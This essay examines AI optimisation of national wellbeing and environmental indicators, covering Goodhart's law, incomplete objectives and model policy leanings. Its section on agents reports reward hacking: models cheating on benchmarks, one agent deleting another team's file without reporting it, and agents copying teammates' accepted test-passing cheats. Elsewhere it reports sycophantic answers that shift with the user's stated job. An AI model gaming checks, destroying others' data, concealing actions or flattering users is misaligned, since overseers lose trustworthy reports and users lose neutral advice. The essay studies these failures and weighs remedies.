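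By September, more than 160 governments and organisations had sent in comments. The United Nations (2026) reports that opinion remained split over whether to have no headline number, a few, or a single index. Talks resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia, and should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Mexico has already matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics, and Britain already tracks 59 wellbeing indicators of its own. Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon think publishing such figures achieves little unless governments also use them to shape budgets.

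### What an AI can do without weights

An official who gave this dashboard to an AI could not avoid taking sides by using equal weights, because weights can be equal in different ways, which would rank many policies differently. If all 31 indicators count equally, deaths in conflict and healthy life expectancy each have 3.2 per cent of the weight. If the framework's four parts count equally instead, and so do the themes within each part, deaths in conflict have 8.3 per cent and healthy life expectancy only 1.6 per cent. For some indicators, it is also unclear whether the AI should treat a rise as an improvement. A rise in the share of time people spend on unpaid housework and care, for example, could mean that parents have more time with their children or that women have lost their jobs.

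Without weighting the indicators, an AI can still discard a policy that is worse than another on one indicator and no better on the rest. This helps less as indicators are added. If each indicator were equally likely to favour either of two policies, independently of the others, one policy would be better on all three of three indicators a quarter of the time. With 31 indicators, one would be better on all of them about once in a billion comparisons. Real indicators often move together, so this would happen more often in practice, but most serious choices would still involve a trade-off.

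The AI could also show which values lead to which policy. For policies A and B, it could report that A scores higher on an ordinary average unless people care considerably more about the environment than about income. It could also calculate that A scores higher under 57 per cent of all possible sets of weights, but this isn't evidence for A, because nobody holds many of those weights. A more useful report would describe the trade-off itself, in tonnes and pounds if possible.

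Officials could avoid weighting the aims by using thresholds and asking the AI to list every policy that meets them. They would still have to choose the thresholds, and the AI might find hundreds of policies that pass, or none. If none passed, it could report which thresholds conflict and how far officials would have to relax each one.

Another option is to infer weights from past decisions, as Trott and colleagues did for governments in the pandemic. If a council has repeatedly approved roads through woodland, the AI can estimate how little weight the council gave to trees. The estimate may reflect lobbying or ignorance more than what residents wanted, and an AI that adopted it would repeat old mistakes more consistently. The council could instead use the estimate to consider whether it still agrees with its past decisions.

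A decision-making AI has a harder problem, because it must choose even when the indicators conflict. It would also have to act on forecasts, since several of the UN indicators currently arrive two to four years late. Because the dashboard has no indicators yet for a country's effects on others, an AI that relied on it could easily miss a forest felled abroad to supply timber at home. Legislators could tell such a system to leave the current policy in place and refer the question back to them whenever the answer depended on weights they had not approved. That would favour the existing policy, even if it was doing harm.

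## How optimising an indicator can misdirect policy

Even if legislators agreed on how much weight to give each goal, they would still have to measure those goals with statistics, which are only proxies for what they want. A proxy can be reliable for decades while people only monitor it, then fail when a government or an AI starts trying to raise it. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once officials use it for control. Goodhart's law is now better known in a broader form, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The psychologist Donald Campbell separately warned that the more a social indicator affects decisions, the more people will corrupt it.

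### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimising a measure can fail, which often occur together. The simplest is selecting on noise, where a high score partly reflects error in the measure. In 2015 Ireland's GDP rose by about 25 per cent, mainly because a few multinational companies moved patents and other assets there. An AI that recommended copying the country with the highest growth that year would have chosen Ireland, even though the rise was mainly an accounting change.

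Choosing the policy with the highest score favours policies with lucky forecast errors as well as good policies. If the policies' true values and the forecast errors both follow bell curves with the same spread, a policy that scores 6 points above average will typically be only 3 points better than average. An analyst who knows the size of the errors can correct for this. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the harm depends on how common very large errors are. If the errors follow a bell curve, the top-scoring policy is still fairly good. If huge errors are much more common than huge benefits, higher scores among the top scorers go with worse results.

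An indicator can also track a goal over the usual range of values but stop tracking it outside that range. A hospital that fills 85 per cent of its beds wastes less than one that fills 60 per cent, but a hospital at 99 per cent has too few free beds for the victims of a coach crash. Similarly, a planner who learned from poor countries that higher incomes go with much longer lives would overestimate how much growth would lengthen lives in a rich one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that this failure is harder to foresee than errors from noise, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

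Raising an indicator that is correlated with a goal but doesn't cause it wastes effort, even when the indicator stays within its usual range. Graduates earn more than other workers, partly because universities admit people who would have earned more anyway. A government that doubled the number of graduates would therefore raise the new graduates' incomes by less than the existing pay gap. A policy can also weaken a real link between an indicator and a goal. In an example from Manheim and Garrabrant, a planner uses wind speeds to decide where to put wind turbines, then builds so many that they slow the wind.

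The last mechanism is manipulation of the indicator. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. French officials in Hanoi did have a similar problem in 1902, when they paid for rat tails and later found tailless rats running about the city.

### The theorem on incomplete objectives

An AI can do harm even with perfectly accurate indicators if its objective omits something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove when this happens in a simple model, which makes these assumptions:

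- People care about a number of goods, *L*, and more of any one makes them better off.
- The goods compete for limited resources, so once people are using everything, more of one means less of another.
- Each good has a lowest possible level.
- The AI's objective covers only *J* of the goods, where *J* is smaller than *L*.
- The AI keeps going until it can raise its objective no further.

The first theorem in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" is that if the AI settles at a final state, every good its objective omits is at its lowest possible level. Suppose the objective omits wildlife, and wildlife is still above its minimum. The AI could then score higher by giving up a little more wildlife and using the land to raise something its objective includes, so it has not reached a final state.

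That may not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable, but the second theorem gives the conditions under which welfare eventually falls below any given level. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad for people, which is usual when each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last or costs more to produce. Second, at least one omitted good must be able to fall so far that the loss outweighs the gains. Neither a better choice of the *J* goods nor a different method of optimisation prevents this outcome.

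Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but the objective covers only the first two. As the system optimises that objective, total welfare rises at first and then falls, and the same happens whichever two of the four the objective covers. A good early record is therefore weak evidence that an incomplete objective is safe.

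The model assumes that all goods compete for resources, but in real economies some goods help to produce others. Clean air keeps workers healthy, so an AI told to raise GDP would have a reason to protect it until further improvement no longer raised GDP. It would look after soil that farmers need but might ignore a rare orchid. The theorem also assumes that the AI has the power to carry out its whole plan, but an AI adviser whose proposals parliament amends every year has much less power.

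### A worked example with a floor

Suppose that consumption (*C*) and environment (*E*) share 10 units of resources, and that true welfare is:

*W* = √(*C* × *E*)

People need both goods, since welfare is zero if either is missing. An AI has instructions only to raise *C*, which starts at 2.

| Consumption | Environment | True welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

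Consumption and welfare rise together until *C* reaches 5, and anyone checking the results would be pleased. After that, consumption keeps rising while people become worse off.

A legislature could set a minimum for *E*. The AI would then turn everything above that minimum into consumption, leaving the environment exactly at the minimum.

| Floor on environment | Consumption | True welfare |
|---|---|---|
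| 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.90 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |

Satisficing, which O'Neill and colleagues favour because it stops an AI from pushing one aim to an extreme, therefore helps if legislators set the floor roughly right. A floor of 1 protects too little, and a floor of 9 makes people give up consumption that they value more. Any floor between 2 and 8 leaves people at least as well off as when they started, and missing the best value by one unit lowers welfare by only 0.10.

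Setting floors for both *C* and *E* works better than setting a floor for only one. If both must be at least 4, the AI can choose only values of *C* from 4 to 6, so welfare is at least 4.90.

However, an environmental floor works only if measurement is honest. If an environment of 1 can be recorded as 4, a floor of 4 allows consumption of 9, and welfare falls to 3.

### Official growth and night-time lights

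Governments have strong motives to improve a statistic instead of the thing it measures, and some governments control the office that compiles it. The Soviet Union executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because it found their results unsatisfactory.

Satellite images can help check reported GDP growth, because towns use more light at night as they get richer. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, used night lights to supplement official growth figures in countries with poor data. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used them to look for exaggerated figures. If lights grow by 10 per cent in both a democracy and an autocracy, reported GDP should on average rise by similar amounts. Across 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, it rose more in autocracies for the same growth in lights. Martinez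 estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent. In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, a true rate of 2 per cent would be reported as 2.7 per cent. At those rates, an economy that grew by 49 per cent over 20 years would appear to have grown by 70 per cent.

In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), Martinez found that the gap was not explained by differences in industry, urbanisation and access to electricity, which could make autocracies' economies give off less light for each pound of output. The timing also points to manipulation. The gap was wider in years of low growth and before elections. Among poor countries receiving aid, it appeared only after they became too rich to qualify for grants and cheap loans, and so had less reason to look poor.

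The gap appeared only in investment and government spending. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy that autocratic governments avoid inflating figures that others can check, such as trade. Lights are a rough measure because satellites detect cities much better than farms. The average for autocracies is therefore more reliable than a correction for any one country.

Elected governments also have a motive to overstate growth. Ho Fai Chan and colleagues compared official growth figures with night-time lights in democracies and found that a 1 per cent overstatement was associated with a rise of about 0.5 per cent in the share of voters who intended to support the government.

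Even an AI that was not trying to deceive anyone would give autocracies too much credit if it learned which policies raise growth from inflated official figures. In Martinez's draft, correcting the figures raised the number of countries rated "free" among the 20 fastest-growing from 4 to 9.

### A hospital target

In the early 2000s, England required emergency departments to deal with almost all patients within four hours, and ambulances to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described in 2006 how some services met the targets. In 2003, officials measured emergency departments over a single week, so some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for that week. Some patients waited in ambulances outside until the hospital was ready for the four hours to begin. About a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response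 times to bring them under eight minutes.

The four-hour target still did a lot of good. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated that it shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and cut their death rate by 14 per cent, although doctors also admitted more people to expensive hospital wards. A government deciding whether to keep a gamed target should compare it with having no target, and the four-hour target looks worthwhile by that comparison.

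### Greener indicators

Replacing GDP with a greener indicator gives people a reason to game the new indicator instead. HFC-23, a waste gas from making a refrigerant, warms the planet more than 10,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, an international climate treaty, factories could earn carbon credits by destroying it. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported in 2015 that plants in Russia produced unprecedented amounts of waste gas once they could earn these credits. An AI told to maximise the tonnes of emissions avoided could also recommend producing more waste gas in order to destroy it.

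Targeting forest area can also misdirect policy. International statistics count timber plantations as forest, so a country that fells old woodland and plants eucalyptus may report no loss of forest.

Even night-time lights are a trustworthy indicator mainly because nobody has had much reason to fake them. If lenders based interest rates on them, some governments would probably install street lamps on empty roads to borrow at lower rates.

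### AI agents that exploit measured tasks

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) described the language models in its experiments as too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, but warned that later models might. Current agents do exploit the checks on their work, which researchers call reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table includes its results for the two worst models, as reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

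| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

One agent was assigned to free space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report doing so. It met its measured goal by sacrificing something the measure omitted, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts.

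Small differences between models in the tracker mean little. Faisal reports a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 per cent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

The British government's AI Security Institute checked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, counting any action that broke the rules or went outside the scope of the task. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five leading models it tested cheated without being prompted to, and when asked afterwards they called it wrong less than half the time.

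*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) investigated what triggers cheating by giving agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault, but some cheated by writing code to produce the answer needed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. When agents worked alone with an OpenAI model called gpt-5.6-luna, 7 per cent cheated. In a later experiment with single agents, one sentence turned the visible tests from a measure into a target by stating that code which passed them would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

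Agents also learned to cheat from one another. Among those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Cheating could carry over to a new problem in the same conversation. Of the agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had started with an empty record. But in networks of 256 agents, where nobody labelled the cheats as accepted, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

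Only part of this applies to national policy. Vaid used only programming problems in which correct code could never pass the faulty test, and planted the first cheat in most experiments. A finance ministry's AI would usually wait months for official figures and have no access to the office that compiles them. None of these studies tested whether an agent in charge of a tax or an emissions cap would falsify an indicator.

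If a government set an impossible target, such as a 30 per cent cut in emissions within a year, and accepted any report that showed the cut, its AI would be in much the same position as Vaid's agents. The AI might be able to meet the target without falsifying anything, by moving emissions into a category that the target left out. An agency could copy the trick from another agency's approved report.

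The choice of model would matter a great deal. When Claude Opus 5.5 saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But if the 0.8 per cent rate of cheating carried over to a system that made 1,000 decisions a month, officials would still have to find about eight bad ones.

### How well the remedies work

In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) regards some distortion as unavoidable when people use metrics to steer a system. The remedies can therefore reduce the damage, but none makes an indicator safe to maximise.

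**More indicators.** Adding *E* to the AI's objective would solve the worked example, because the objective would then cover everything people cared about. Nobody has a complete list of what people in a country care about. A longer list leaves fewer things unprotected, but the incomplete-objective theorem applies whether the list omits one good or a hundred, and Manheim and Garrabrant expect several metrics to behave much like a single one.

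A second measure of the same thing can be more useful than a measure of something new. While Argentina's government was publishing false inflation figures, the economist Alberto Cavallo exposed them by collecting prices from online shops. To hide the real inflation rate, the government would have had to fake those prices as well.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an AI keeps every good omitted from its objective at its present level, and the objective values the listed goods as people do, then any increase in the objective also makes people better off. But the AI would have to know what the omitted goods were, and the original problem was that nobody could list them. Holding those goods fixed can also block improvements. In the worked example, it would keep *E* at 8 and welfare at 4, although a welfare of 5 is possible.

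A government could instead limit the AI to policies similar to ones countries have already tried, where past data are a better guide. This should prevent many of the failures that occur at extremes, but it would also rule out bold policies, such as cutting emissions faster than any country has yet managed.

Suppose the AI in the worked example moves one unit a year from environment to consumption, and legislators can stop it at each periodic review.

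| Years until the first review | Consumption by then | True welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.58 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 |

Legislators who reviewed the results every year could still miss the best point to stop the AI, because the UN's indicators can lag by years. With a three-year delay, they would see consumption at 5 when it had already reached 8.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version of this remedy, each review changes the objective to cover the goods that would then benefit people most for the resources they use. They prove that welfare will keep rising if the AI changes the world slowly enough between reviews and wastes nothing. If the AI might be wasteful, only switching it off at once is guaranteed to avoid a loss. Revising the objective while also freezing other goods leads to the best possible outcome in the model, but it requires the assumptions behind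 both methods.

Revising indicators also lets politicians drop one when it becomes embarrassing. A fixed timetable for revisions and an independent statistical office would make this harder.

**Audits.** In a draft paper, Martinez found no sign of exaggerated growth in autocracies that subscribed to an International Monetary Fund standard for the quality and availability of statistics. This is encouraging, though governments with honest figures may have been more willing to sign up. Auditors also need to vary when and how they check. English hospitals prepared for the week when officials measured them, and Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleanly when their software detected a laboratory test. Researchers found the cars' higher emissions by measuring their exhaust on the road.

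Catching a cheat does not always stop others from copying it. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a teammate's cheat then cheated themselves. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance. Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated after no warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. An auditor of government AI systems would therefore do well to keep rejected cheats out of the files that other agents read.

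Officials can also admit that a target is flawed. When Vaid added a note that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86 to 44 per cent in an older model, gpt-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 per cent in gpt-5.6-luna. A ministry could go further by letting its AI report that no honest policy would meet the target, and counting that report as completing the task.

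## What language models favour when no objective is given

If a government sets no target for an AI, the AI has no indicator to game, but its advice will still favour some aims over others. If a minister asks a language model whether to adopt a tax reform and doesn't say what the reform is for, the model has to decide how much weight to give each aim. Researchers have tried to infer this weighting from models' answers to policy scenarios, surveys, referendums and budget exercises.

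### Scores for economic policies

Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, ran a conjoint experiment on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. In this opinion research method, respondents judge many combinations of features, and the researcher works out how much each feature changes their answers. Chupilkin told the model to act as a minister or central bank governor, described a policy, and gave it staff forecasts for seven outcomes over two years. The model then scored the policy from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt).

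Each of the seven outcomes had a higher and a lower version, which makes 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Chupilkin paired every combination with each of five policies (a fiscal stimulus, an interest-rate decision, freer trade, a tax reform and a regulatory reform) and ran each of the 640 scenarios 100 times.

| Outcome | Higher version, compared with lower | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 2 points above the baseline forecast, not 0.5 | +2.9 |
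| Inflation | 5%, not about 2% | −7.1 |
| Public debt | 90% of GDP, not below 60% | −9.0 |
| Financial risk | Bank stress more likely, not a stable system | −12.7 |
| Inequality | Gini index up 2 points, not down 2 | −14.3 |
| Environmental harm | Emissions and local pollution rise, not fall | −14.5 |
| Unemployment | Higher, not lower | −15.9 |

A policy with the higher levels of growth and pollution would therefore score about 11.5 points less than one with the lower levels of both. Growth mattered most for the regulatory reform, at 5.5 points, and made no clear difference to the interest-rate decision.

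These figures do not show that the model was indifferent to growth. Growth was positive in both versions, so the model never had to judge a stagnant or shrinking economy, which is what a degrowth plan would involve. The sizes of the effects also can't be compared. An extra 1.5 points of growth for two years makes an economy about 3 per cent larger, but the scenarios didn't specify how much pollution would rise, so nobody can calculate how much income the model would give up to avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide. People also value growth partly because it creates jobs, which the scenarios listed separately, so the experiment measured only the value of extra output when the model already knew about jobs, debt and inequality.

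Chupilkin repeated the stimulus scenarios with four other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All five reacted most strongly to unemployment, while the effect of higher growth ranged from −0.9 to +6.3 points. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may respond differently.

### Environmental attitudes compared with the German public

Newer models also tend to express green views. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) put questions from a long-running German government survey to 31 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared the answers with those of 2,552 people surveyed in 2024. Seven questions formed an index of emotional concern, such as worry about the environment that future generations will inherit, and ten more formed an index of how people think about environmental problems. Both run from 0 to 10.

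On both indices, 19 of the 31 models scored above the German average and 4 scored below it. But 22 fell within one standard deviation of that average, a range that covers about 68 per cent of Germans. A typical model therefore answered like a fairly green German rather than an activist.

Three of the survey's statements are directly about growth: the industrialised world has long since reached natural limits to growth, people must find ways to live well independently of growth, and the economy needs more growth even if the environment suffers. Kunkel and colleagues combined the answers to these with answers to seven other statements, so a high score does not show whether a model rejected growth or merely agreed that everyone shares responsibility for the environment.

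The models' answers were less green when the question was about carbon prices. Most gave figures between 50 and 200 euros for what it should cost to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide. The German Environment Agency, where some of the researchers work, estimates the damage at 300 euros, so a carbon tax at those prices would charge polluters for between a sixth and two-thirds of it. Eleven models gave figures of up to 100 euros, roughly in line with the price of European Union carbon permits, which averaged about 73 euros at auction in 2025. These models may have been repeating a familiar market price.

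The official estimate depends on the weight placed on future generations, so a lower figure is not necessarily a mistake. Kunkel and colleagues also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the prices, because models handle large numbers badly. When asked about preserving ecosystems, the same model could give answers that differed by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question referred to billions or trillions.

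### How answers change with the person asking

Kunkel and colleagues then tested three models with six professional roles, including the finance chief of a large corporation, an economically liberal politician and an employee of a campaigning charity. In one version they assigned the role to the model ("You are..."), and in the other the user claimed it ("I am..."). If a model's answers change in the second version, that is a sign of sycophancy, the tendency to match answers to a user's apparent beliefs.

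A model's two index scores can be plotted as a point on a graph, and the change is the distance that point moves. If both scores fall by 1, for example, the distance is 1.41. The table shows the average distance across the six roles.

| Model | Role assigned to the model | Role claimed by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 |

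These shifts are large, because nearly all the models' scores lay between 6 and 10 without roles. All three models became greener in the charity role and tended to become less green in the liberal politician role.

Sycophancy is harder to notice than a slant the user asked for, as when an official tells a model to argue like a finance chief. A treasury official and an environmental campaigner could each mention their job, ask the same question about a new airport, and come away thinking that a neutral adviser agreed with them. Some systems remember personal details from earlier conversations, so users might not have to mention their job again.

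Every scenario in Chupilkin's study cast the model as a minister or a central banker, so the scores may also partly reflect its predictions of how such people behave.

### Conventional remedies for environmental problems

*Does artificial intelligence bias perceptions of environmental challenges?* (2025), by Hamish van der Ven and colleagues, examined what models propose when nobody gives them a list of answers, which a questionnaire can't show. The researchers used 14 prompts about the causes, effects and solutions of nine environmental problems, and collected 1,512 answers from four chatbots, according to Vote Earth Now's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions*.

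The chatbots mostly suggested gradual changes, such as cleaner technology, public awareness campaigns and education. In UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, van der Ven writes that they avoided suggesting a rethink of endless economic growth. They also blamed governments for environmental problems far more often than they blamed businesses or financial organisations.

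Whether this is bias depends on what the answers are compared with. Van der Ven wanted bolder responses such as degrowth, but the evidence that degrowth would work is thin, and many climate experts would also start with cleaner technology. Omitting degrowth is a more serious fault when a user has asked for the full range of options. Van der Ven's complaint about awareness campaigns is stronger, because the chatbots kept recommending them despite what van der Ven calls overwhelming evidence that they don't work.

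The chatbots included GPT-4 and Claude 2, according to TUN's *Study Uncovers Biases in AI Chatbots’ Environmental Discussions*. Both are now very old. Updated versions in the study were just as biased as earlier ones, but they also came out before 2025.

The three studies only partly support O'Neill and colleagues' fear that AI will adopt the growth economy's goals. Models gave growth little weight when researchers listed it among seven outcomes, but they left out remedies that challenge growth when they drew up their own list. This combination is closest to a green growth position.

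### From stated views to votes and budgets

A model's answers to a survey may be a poor guide to its advice on a real bill. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared the two in Switzerland. Sixty-six models completed a questionnaire that members of parliament had also answered. Leading models from nine developers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then voted on 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused to vote so often that Barmettler left it out of the main results.

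On the questionnaire, the remaining eight models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party, but on the referendums they agreed with the Centre party 22 points more. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it took in the referendums. The correlation was −0.25, indistinguishable from zero with only eight models.

Grok voted yes in only 3 of the 48 referendums and Mistral in 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Such a model would probably advise against both introducing a carbon tax and abolishing an existing one.

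The contrast may be smaller than it looks. Some of the questionnaire was also quite concrete, such as a question about a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The models may also have remembered the referendum results, since GPT-5.4 sided with the majority in 47 of the 48 votes. Centre parties often end up on the winning side of Swiss referendums, so a model that recalled the results would look centrist whatever its leanings. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement for votes held after a model's release, but there were few such votes.

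Other research finds a gap between the values models state and the choices they make. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard values questionnaire and 3,000 dilemmas based on Reddit posts, on topics such as careers, money and family. The values the models endorsed correlated at only 0.32 with the values behind their choices. The correlation for people was only slightly higher, at 0.41. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) finds that such gaps persist even when models reason explicitly before responding.

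Models' stated attitudes predict some of their advice. In Kunkel and colleagues' study, models that scored higher on survey questions about thinking about the environment also recommended lifestyles with lower emissions. But the scores were only weakly related to the prices the models put on environmental damage. The survey asked about matters close to advice such as flying less, but left out the costs involved in a carbon price or a vote on a bill.

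In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) told four models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas.

| Area | Models' average share | Approximate actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | About 15% | 40–45% |
| Health | About 19% | 25–30% |
| Employment | About 11% | 5–6% |
| Housing | About 9% | 1–3% |

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that the models mirrored public debate, in which housing and jobs get more attention than pensions. Part of the gap between the models' allocations and actual spending arises because the models also had to fund education, justice and the environment, while the reference budget consists almost entirely of pensions, health and benefits. That would reduce the share left for pensions, but it does not explain why housing received about four times its actual share.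 Although a country may decide to spend more on housing, adopting these figures would mean cutting most of its pension spending.

### Where the leanings come from

If Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán are right, models learn which problems are prominent from their training text. Later training seems to have more effect on which side they take. According to studies that Barmettler reviews, models start near the political centre and move left when developers train them to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, which encourages sycophancy in models.

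Kunkel and colleagues found no systematic link between a model's environmental attitudes and its size, age or country of origin. They suggest that companies produce similar models because they share training methods, generate artificial training data in similar ways and aim for the same benchmarks. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the same model before and after each stage of training, and companies rarely release the intermediate versions.

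Even a small amount of further training can have side effects. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that training models further on economic material with a political slant also changed their answers about the environment and nature. A finance ministry that adapted a model using its own economic papers could therefore unintentionally change the model's environmental advice.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered 12 models a choice between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and another with 12 and 20 per cent. Without instructions about risk, every model was risk-averse, but the degree varied between developers. Adding a third option clearly worse than one of the others could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Deliberate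 training could also set the level of risk tolerance. When Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to match levels they had chosen in advance, its choices matched those levels closely.

Attitudes to risk matter for environmental policy because much of the case for acting early is that it could prevent unlikely but severe damage. However, Buchanan and Foster tested only investments, and a model that invests cautiously might respond differently to the risk of a fishery collapsing.

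### What developers' rules require on political questions

The leading developers publish rules for how their models should behave. In an article about its rules, the Model Spec, OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is its own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Its models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A model that follows these rules should not decide on its own to steer a government towards growth or sustainability.

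According to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version forbids targeted manipulation of political views. By default, a model should also take an objective point of view and be willing to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* notes that a user can ask for help starting a tobacco company without getting unprompted ethical questions. A minister who asked for a plan to maximise GDP might likewise get one that doesn't mention emissions.

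Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets similar defaults. Claude should be even-handed, give balanced information on political questions, and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. It should generally keep its opinions on contested political issues to itself, as most professionals who deal with the public do.

Companies have a commercial reason to appear neutral. In July 2025, the US government ordered that AI systems bought by federal agencies show "ideological neutrality", according to Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. That October, OpenAI published a test of about 500 questions based on US party platforms and prominent cultural issues, with each topic worded in five ways from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. According to the same article, OpenAI never defined bias. The test checks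 whether a model expresses personal opinions, echoes a user's emotional language or covers only one side.

A model could pass that test and still favour some aims over others. Rules about balance work best when a user asks an openly political question, such as whether growth is good. A request to divide a budget or rank six tax rates looks technical, but the model can't answer it without weighting the aims. The experiments by Chupilkin and by Kunkel and colleagues make these weights unusually visible because they allowed only a number as an answer. In ordinary use, a model might describe several options and their drawbacks, leaving more of the choice to the official.

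### When many officials use similar models

An official can state the objective. In the simulated economies, giving a model different objectives was enough to move its tax advice in opposite directions. Where the objective leaves something open, a ministry should test the model on the kind of bill it handles, since a survey of the model's attitudes may not predict its advice. Staff could submit the same bill without names or job titles, then as if from the treasury, then as if from an environmental group. If the recommendation changes, they should not treat it as neutral advice.

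Consulting a different model may not provide an independent second opinion. In Huang and colleagues' study, the correlation between any two models' choices was at least 0.99, while the correlation between two people's choices ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of this difference arose because each person answered only about 110 questions and most models answered 15,000, so chance affected the people's results more. But Barmettler found that leading models from different families agreed on the Swiss questionnaire slightly more often than politicians from the same party did.

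When officials rely on the same advice, they can all fail at once. Suppose officials in five cities each have an independent 20 per cent chance of choosing a bad heating plan. On average, one city chooses badly, and all five do about once in 3,000 times. If they all follow a model that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the average number of bad plans falls to one half, but all five cities fail together 10 per cent of the time. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a stronger result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, that people can end up worse off overall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is better than every alternative available to each of them.

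Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think critics have exaggerated the problem. They discuss decisions such as hiring and lending, and find the common objections mistaken or not decisive. In the heating example, each city would be right to prefer the model if it cared only about its own plan. Joint failure matters more when cities depend on the same power grid or on one another's help. Identical choices also give governments less to learn from, because nobody can compare two carbon taxes if every country adopts the same one.

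*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), which draws on programming contests, finds that AI can standardise people's tools while their strategies stay varied. Strategies are more likely to converge when users also let the model choose the approach. A ministry that drafts three plans and asks a model to estimate their costs will probably keep more variety than one that asks the model for a plan.

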